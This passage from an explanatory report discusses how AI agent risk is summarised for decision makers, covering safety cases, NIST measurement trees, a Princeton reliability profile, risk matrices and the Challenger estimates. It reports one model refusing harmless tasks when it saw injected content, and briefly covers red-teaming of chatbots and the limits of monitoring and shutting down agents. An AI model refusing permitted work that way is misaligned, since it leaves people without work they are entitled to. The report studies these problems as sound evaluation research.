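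To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials with no failures. Tests alone couldn't support that claim, so the company would have to rely on an argument about how its safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues started from a published Google DeepMind safety case for the underlying AI and adapted it to the company.

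Part of the argument is that RobotCorp can shut the agent down if it misbehaves. Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges about timing: responding to a detected problem takes time, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and its code may already be in shipped products. Shutting down the agent doesn't remove its code from a robot in a customer's factory, and a score for how often monitors catch the agent wouldn't account for that problem.

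Most buyers would find it hard to copy this exercise. Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model itself that customers could build into their own. Anthropic's risk reports contain similar arguments, but they don't cover a particular customer's tools and safeguards. The shop with the refund agent would have to fill this gap with its own tests.

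AI has also made it easier to produce a convincing safety case that nobody understands. A language model can write a coherent argument in minutes, including plausible doubts and answers to them. A careful reader could see the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case, which took people years to write, but might miss the same gaps in a fluent one written by a model.

To deal with this, Barrett and colleagues would have the decision maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement". The statement must show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the refund agent, a reviewer could ask the executive what would happen if the payment system allowed second refunds. To show that they understand the argument, the executive would need to answer that each success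 could then cost more than $200, not just that the agent passed its tests.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but haven't yet tried them on decision makers. A busy executive might have someone else, or a language model, write the statement. A short conversation with someone who knows the case well would be harder to fake.

### What an executive gains and loses

An executive can disagree with one step of a safety case without rejecting the whole assessment. A finance director who thinks 3,000 fraud attempts is too low can use a higher figure and check whether the claim still holds. The executive can also make someone responsible for each assumption, which isn't possible with a percentage or letter grade.

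One drawback of safety cases is how long they take. Because agents change so often, a case that takes months to write could describe an agent that no longer exists. A table like the one for the refund agent takes much less work to update, and is probably enough when the company can lose only a modest amount. An agent that could injure people needs a fuller case and outsiders to challenge it, even if that delays its release.

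The need for expertise is harder to reduce. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that UK regulators are short of technical staff and struggle to recruit AI specialists. An executive without such staff has to take a reviewer's word that the argument is sound, and so relies on a verdict again. A well-written argument may even make that executive more confident than a bare score would, without making its mistakes any easier for them to find.

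Even then, an executive can ask for a list of the assumptions, with the name of the person who would notice if each one failed. For the refund agent, the list contains one assumption and the name of one person on the payments team.

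## Summaries that keep their parts visible

Few companies have time to write a safety case for every agent, and few executives can check one. It takes less work to publish the score with the component scores that produced it, so that anyone who doubts the total can see where it came from. Researchers at NIST (the US standards institute) and Princeton University have each developed such a summary.

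### Measurement trees

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) call NIST's version a measurement tree. The data are its leaves. Each node above them represents a named concept, such as resistance to attack, and has a stated rule for combining the values below it. The top node, or root, summarises all the data.

Their example uses four data points: 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose these are risk scores for the online shop's refund agent, where 1 and 3 come from security tests and both 2s come from tests of ordinary service:

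| Node | Using the mean | Using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Security (1 and 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Service (2 and 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Root | 2 | 3 |

The mean makes the agent look equally risky in both areas, while the maximum carries the worst security result up to the root. Grouping the same values differently also changes the score at the root. If the 1 has a node to itself and the other three values share one, the node means are 1 and 2.33, and the root falls from 2 to 1.67 because the 1 now counts as much as the other three values together.

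Two trees with the same structure and rules can be compared node by node. One system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every node and better at one or more. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it can leave some pairs unranked.

*AgentAtlas* (2026) contains such a pair. In an illustrative run, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.95 for control but only 0.28 for staying useful, because it refused harmless tasks when it could see injected content. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.91 and 0.98. Averaging the two scores would put GPT-5.4 mini far ahead, but under the partial ordering neither model ranks above the other.

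Adding nodes makes a clear winner less likely. If two systems each have an even chance of being ahead at every node, independently, the chance that one of them is ahead at all n nodes is

2 × (1/2)^n

If two systems are equally likely to win on each node, and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins on every node is 25% for three nodes and about one in 2,000 for twelve. Such winners should be more common in practice, since a system that does well on one test tends to do well on others. But an executive choosing between two products may often learn only that neither is better at everything.

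### The Contextual Robustness Index

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that NIST tried out measurement trees in a pilot with seven AI applications submitted by five organisations. The applications were chatbots meant to plan trips, discuss television series without spoilers, or plan meals around dietary needs. NIST (2025) used spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information.

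Testers ran scripted prompts (a small benchmark), had red teamers try to break each application's rules, and had ordinary users try the applications and fill in questionnaires. Experts annotated the conversations. Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three applications, based on 196 sessions, 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users.

They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined the answers mostly with means. The root, called the Contextual Robustness Index, is the maximum of the three test scores. The last row below shows what the mean would have given:

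| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Index (maximum)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Mean of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the three agents, even though the travel planner looks best. Each column combines a different model with a different task, so a high score could come from a poor model or a hard task. The pilot also didn't measure the scores' uncertainty.

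The meal planner shows why uncertainty matters. Its score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts, and NIST lists only eight of them, all about a Fourth of July cookout. Small samples often produce extreme scores, and the index takes the highest score, so it can depend on the weakest evidence in the tree.

The tree shows that red teamers and users mostly didn't find serious problems, though someone who saw only the 6.30 might assume they did. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons they didn't, and a developer would respond differently to each. Users may have missed errors that the experts caught, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

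The TV guide's index depends on a less obvious choice, the tree's use of a median to combine scores from users' answers to five questions. The scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, so the median was 5.00. A mean would give 3.33 and lower the index from 4.29 to 3.55. The 0 came from the question about spoilers, so the median gave no weight to users' judgment of how well the application had followed its main rule. Either a median or a mean is defensible, but outsiders can check the effect of the choice only because NIST published the whole tree.

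### The Princeton reliability profile

Rabanser and colleagues designed their profile for agents. It has twelve metrics in four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
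| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures.

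The metric for consistent outcomes shows what a success rate leaves out. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every task. Both have the same overall success rate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, because it might fail at any task.

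Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

The models became much more accurate over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before. Most handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

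These results cover two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks, so a company whose agent reads outside email needs an attack success rate as well as this profile.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The profile's overall score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety has a separate score, the one applied earlier to Agents A and B (1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity), because Rabanser and colleagues consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, and the share of tasks with a severe violation rises from 1% to 11%. Its safety score falls from 0.99 to 0.89, but an average of all four dimensions would fall by only 0.025.

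This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks, since a minor violation counts as 0.25. The two underlying metrics, compliance and severity, distinguish these agents. The first scores 0.99 on compliance and 0 on severity, while the second scores 0.96 and 0.75 (higher is better on both). But "high" is the top severity level, so even these metrics may not distinguish a large wrong refund from the loss of a company's entire database.

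### The uncertainty of a composite score

A score's margin of error is also easy to get wrong when its components share test data. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, illustrate this with a chain of two agents. They give each agent a score that combines accuracy, robustness and explainability, and multiply the two:

0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827

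The "agents" are two statistical models that predict credit risk, tested on the same 300 loan records. If those records are unusually easy, both scores will be too high. To measure this effect, Sokolov and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from the records, with replacement, and recalculated both scores each time. The correlation between the scores was 0.712.

When two components contribute about equally to the uncertainty, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the width of the confidence interval by

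√(1 + ρ) = √1.712 ≈ 1.31

Treating the errors as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.796 to 0.857. Including the correlation widens it to 0.787 to 0.867. If the pass mark were 0.79, the chain would pass with the narrower interval, which lies entirely above the mark. The wider interval includes the mark, so the right verdict would be "undecided", a verdict Sokolov and colleagues want evaluators to be able to give. For most pass marks, the verdict would be the same with either interval.

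They also simulated a more realistic chain, in which one checker authorises an agent's action and another verifies it afterwards. The correlation in that chain was 0.314, and ignoring it made the interval 11% too narrow. In some of their other tests, assuming independence made the interval slightly too wide, so evaluators have to measure the correlation rather than add a standard allowance.

The correlation here affects only the margin of error, whereas in the earlier example of a filter and a human reviewer it changed the share of dangerous actions that got through. An executive who sees two scores multiplied together could easily mistake the 0.827 for the probability that both agents behave well.

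Sokolov and colleagues propose issuing each score with a certificate listing the interval, the method and a date for remeasurement, 90 days later in their example. They also warn that the usual methods for calculating an interval can fail when a score is the minimum of several components and two of them nearly tie. The same problem should affect a score that is a maximum, such as the one at the root of NIST's trees.

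### From a profile to a decision

People can still quote the overall score alone when its parts are published. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says a single number "is often insufficient", but the article also presents the option to zoom out to a high-level score as a feature. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks its agents and has a column for overall reliability. That column excludes safety, so a manager who presented only the overall score to a board would tell it nothing about safety violations. An average that included safety would at least fall slightly when violations increased.

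The choice of parts is also open to dispute. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to Princeton's four dimensions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed the order of two models, Terra and Luna, on its positive measures.

The parts of a summary can even have scales that run in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combined three benchmarks of how models refuse requests and found an average correlation of −0.18 between them. Reversing the scale of one benchmark raised this to 0.78. A tree that used the original scales would have counted better behaviour on one benchmark as worse behaviour overall, even if it showed every part.

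A company that has chosen the components of a summary still needs a way to decide between systems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average with at least two components can rank one system above another that is better on the critical component. It concludes that a score may rank only systems that have met the minimum requirements.

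Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, apply this idea to agents at banks. Their working draft keeps the metrics separate and has evaluators set minimum results, or floors, before testing. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. A profile becomes invalid after certain changes, such as the removal of a critical control.

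The profile has a headline level based on the evidence for the bank's claims about four things: how independently the agent acts, where it operates, what it may do and what controls it. Each claim is at Level 1 if the bank has only asserted it, Level 2 if the bank has tested it and Level 3 if an outside assessor has. The headline is the lowest of the four, so three Level 3s and a Level 1 give Level 1. This keeps strong evidence in one area from hiding weak evidence in another. But the level measures the strength of the evidence, and a director might mistake it for a measure of the agent's safety. A Level 3 agent with wide powers could be more dangerous than a Level 1 agent that only drafts emails.

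A company can settle some of the comparisons that a partial ordering leaves open by setting a minimum score for each component. If it required at least 0.90 for control and 0.50 for usefulness, GPT-5.4 mini would pass and Claude Haiku 4.5 would not. If the minimum for usefulness were 0.25, both would pass, and the company would have to decide how many refused tasks it would accept for slightly better control. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that whether one component may offset another depends on the intended use, so the answer could reasonably differ between a research assistant and a payment agent.

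## How decision makers read colours, words and ranges

A company can choose sensible minimum scores and still present the results in a way that its directors misread. A common format is the risk matrix, a grid that plots the likelihood of a harm against its severity. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, amber or yellow for medium and red for high.

Suppose a company cuts both scales in the middle, at a 50% chance and a $500,000 loss. A risk above both cuts is High, a risk above one is Medium, and a risk below both is Low. Here are four risks from an imaginary agent:

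| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 51% | $510,000 | $260,100 | High |
| Leaked customer records | 49% | $990,000 | $485,100 | Medium |
| Deleted files | 49% | $490,000 | $240,100 | Low |
| Misdirected emails | 51% | $10,000 | $5,100 | Medium |

The leak has nearly twice the expected loss of the wrong refunds but a lower rating. The emails rank above the deleted files, even though the deleted files cost 47 times as much on average.

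The risk analyst Tony Cox described this problem in 2008. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a finer grid can't remove it. If risk is probability times harm, points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downward. The edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal, so some of these curves always pass through cells of different colours.

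### When a matrix does worse than a coin

Cox also found a case in which the colours are worse than useless. Put both scales between 0 and 1 again, cut them at 0.5, and suppose that the more harmful risks are the less likely ones, so that

probability = 0.75 − harm

| Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
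| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

A Medium risk here has one value above 0.5, which forces the other below 0.25, and their product is always less than 0.125. A Low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product is always more than 0.125. Every Medium risk is therefore smaller than every Low one. Using the matrix to decide which of the two to fix first would always give the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

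In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect more harmful events to be less frequent in many settings where people use risk matrices, because organisations have worked hard to make serious accidents rare. AI agents probably fit this pattern too, making many trivial errors and few ruinous ones.

Cox then proposed that, for a matrix to be minimally useful, every red risk should be larger than every green one. Together with two other mild conditions, this leaves only one way to colour a three-by-three grid, with red where probability and harm are both in their highest third, green where either is in its lowest third, and yellow elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone worried about tail risk. If the scales are cut into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, while a 34% chance of about a third of that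 harm is yellow.

Many matrices don't meet even this standard. The oil-industry magazine JPT reports that most papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

### The case for keeping the matrix

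Julian Talbot (2018), who works in risk management, accepts that risk matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them because they produce timely results in a workshop and present a lot of information compactly. He also argues that Cox's objections apply to badly designed matrices, and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. He has a fair point about the size of the errors, but curves of equal risk also cross the cells of a five-by-five grid.

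In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox grants that matrices can be very useful when the more likely harms are also the more severe. Glen Alleman's comment on the Eight to Late post describes a crewed-spaceflight programme that defines each of its five levels in specific engineering terms and has a board review every risk. These practices address vague inputs, which may cause as much trouble as the matrix's geometry.

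The best defence of risk matrices is a test on real data. Vatanpour and colleagues plotted 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood on a matrix. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of case Cox had warned about, yet the matrix separated the infections correctly. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the largest risk rated low was 3.

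Vatanpour and colleagues found a ranking error only when they added four invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, well below the risk of 3 that was rated low. The largest risk in the low category was also about 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers would keep the matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them. Their test was lenient because the matrix and the calculation it had to match used the same severity categories.

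### What readers take from the grid

Even a well-built matrix helps only if people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the UK public. In the first, 1,426 people saw two flood risks, either on one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph. They then answered 8 basic questions, such as how likely risk A was, and 18 harder ones that required comparing risks.

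People with the standard matrix got 6.8 of the 8 basic questions right, but only 7.6 of the 18 comparisons. People with the plain text got 7.2 comparisons right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the dangerous corner got 7.75 right, slightly more than those with text.

Part of the difficulty was the scale. Each level of likelihood was about five times the one below, as in the UK government's risk register, but the axis was labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, half saw those labels and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Both groups had read that each level was five times the last. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second, a large effect by the usual convention (Cohen's *f* = 0.41). The effect was still sizeable (*f* = 0.34) after Sutherland and colleagues dropped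 the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis.

The labels mattered more than the grid. People who saw only text with the 1-to-625 labels averaged 10.9, while those who saw the standard matrix with the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.6. Both groups had a separate key. Readers of an agent's severity scale from L0 to L6 could easily make the same mistake and assume L6 is twice as bad as L3.

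Colour can also mislead people about which risk reduction is worth more. Suppose a company has the budget either to cut one risk from $10 million to $6 million, which leaves it red, or to cut another from $5.1 million to $4.9 million, which turns it from red to amber. The first option is worth 20 times as much, but only the second changes a colour on the chart. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, found preliminary evidence from randomised experiments that people are drawn to options that cross a colour boundary. The effect wasn't consistent across levels of impact, so the finding needs replication. It was stronger among people who were good with numbers, or appeared only among them, so finance directors may be especially susceptible. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, advise leaving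 colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

### Probability words

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for probability. "Virtually certain", for example, means a chance of more than 99%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how the public reads these terms. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, they asked about 10,000 people in 24 countries, and only 27% interpreted the terms as the panel intended. The figure rose to 40% when the numerical range accompanied the word.

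People mostly read high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher, pulling their estimates toward 50%. This matters most at the extremes. If a report calls a filter "virtually certain" to stop an attack and the reader takes that to mean 90%, the reader expects ten times as many attacks to get through as the term allows. Readers' opinions about climate change also affected how they understood the words, so a director who has championed an agent may take an "unlikely" failure to be less probable than a sceptic would.

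Budescu (2016) urged the panel to combine words with numbers and to let authors give a narrower range where the evidence supports one, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". The improvement from 27% to 40% is worth a few extra characters, but most readers still fall outside the intended range.

One objection is that the panel writes for governments, not the public. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". The policymakers may have understood, but their lack of objections doesn't show it, because people who misread "likely" usually don't know they have.

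### Does a range cost trust?

People who write for executives often leave out the margin of error because they fear it will look like weakness. Van der Bles and colleagues tested that fear in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Readers noticed the uncertainty when a report stated it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the report expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

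Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc had people play the manager of a road-maintenance company who must decide each evening whether to pay for salting the roads. If salting costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000 in penalties, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, but the manager can't work out that probability from a forecast low of 34°F alone. Across three experiments, participants who also saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature.

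Joslyn and LeClerc also gave people a recommendation, roughly like a release gate or a red cell. The recommendation alone didn't improve decisions. People made the best decisions when they saw both the recommendation and the uncertainty, so a company can report a clear verdict and a range together.

### The Challenger estimates

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a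 shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman (1987) describes asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify". When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, minus a tiny amount that turned out to be 1 in 100,000.

The story is usually told as engineers against managers, but the fuller list of engine estimates in the appendix is less tidy:

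| Source | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to management's than to the one from Marshall's engineers. Technical training wasn't enough to produce a high estimate, and it may have mattered that their employer sold the engines. A person's role could also change the answer. Feynman recounts that a manager at the company that built the boosters changed his mind about the launch after somebody told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat".

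The flight record couldn't settle the dispute. Challenger was lost on the 25th mission. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before that was 79%, so a clean record was likely on either estimate. Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, cite a later NASA analysis that put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk didn't fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. At 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 12%.

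The hardware provided better evidence, and Feynman shows how officials made it sound reassuring as it passed up to management. On an earlier flight, gas had burned an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail. The designers hadn't expected any erosion, so the burn meant that the joint wasn't working as designed, but officials described it as "a safety factor of three". Inspectors also kept finding cracked turbine blades in the engines. Aviation regulators count a crack as a failure, but NASA counted only a completely broken blade, so it could report that no engine had failed.

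A summary slide about the seals listed the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" and, further down, stated that it was safe to continue flying. The summary had therefore kept the warning, but senior managers told the commission that they hadn't known about the problem. Feynman had learned of it in a day by talking to engineers.

Feynman offers two explanations: managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or they may have believed their own figure because they had so little contact with the engineers. He later leaned toward thinking that those at the top preferred not to hear about difficulties, though he admitted that many people had told him he was wrong. He also found that the shuttle's software team communicated well with its managers. The 1 in 100,000 figure therefore shows the value of asking what a figure is based on, but not that executives generally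 misread risk figures. The range safety officer could point to 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, while nobody could point to similar evidence for 1 in 100,000.

### What is known about busy executives

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public, so the results are limited evidence about boards, whose members could do better or worse. Sutherland and colleagues paid their first group £1.40 for a session that typically took 23 minutes, so people had little reason to try hard. An executive has more at stake and can ask questions, but may spend less than a minute on the page.

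Expertise does not guarantee that people read graphs and scores correctly. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% read ordinary graphs correctly, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales. CVSS users often changed their severity ratings on a second look. Of the 21 people who explored the Systemic Risk Index, far more said they understood its score than said they understood its limits.

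A short summary can contain a range and a second number, and bond investors used the extra detail when Moody's refined its grades. The claim that executives are too short of time for more than a single figure comes mostly from companies that sell single figures. It is plausible, since officials do sign reports they haven't read carefully, as the Nimrod's project team did. There is evidence that giving a range doesn't destroy confidence, at least among the public. A good deal of evidence also suggests that people differ in what they mean by "low" or "likely", and the only reason given for thinking senior people are an exception is that they didn't complain.

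It is harder to say whether a clearer summary would change what executives decide, because people who answer more questions correctly may still approve the same agent, especially if they want it released. A company can test its own directors in ten minutes by giving them summaries of two made-up agents and asking which they would connect to the payment system, and why. Ten directors are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but if four of them pick the more dangerous agent, the company should probably rewrite the summary before using it for a real agent.
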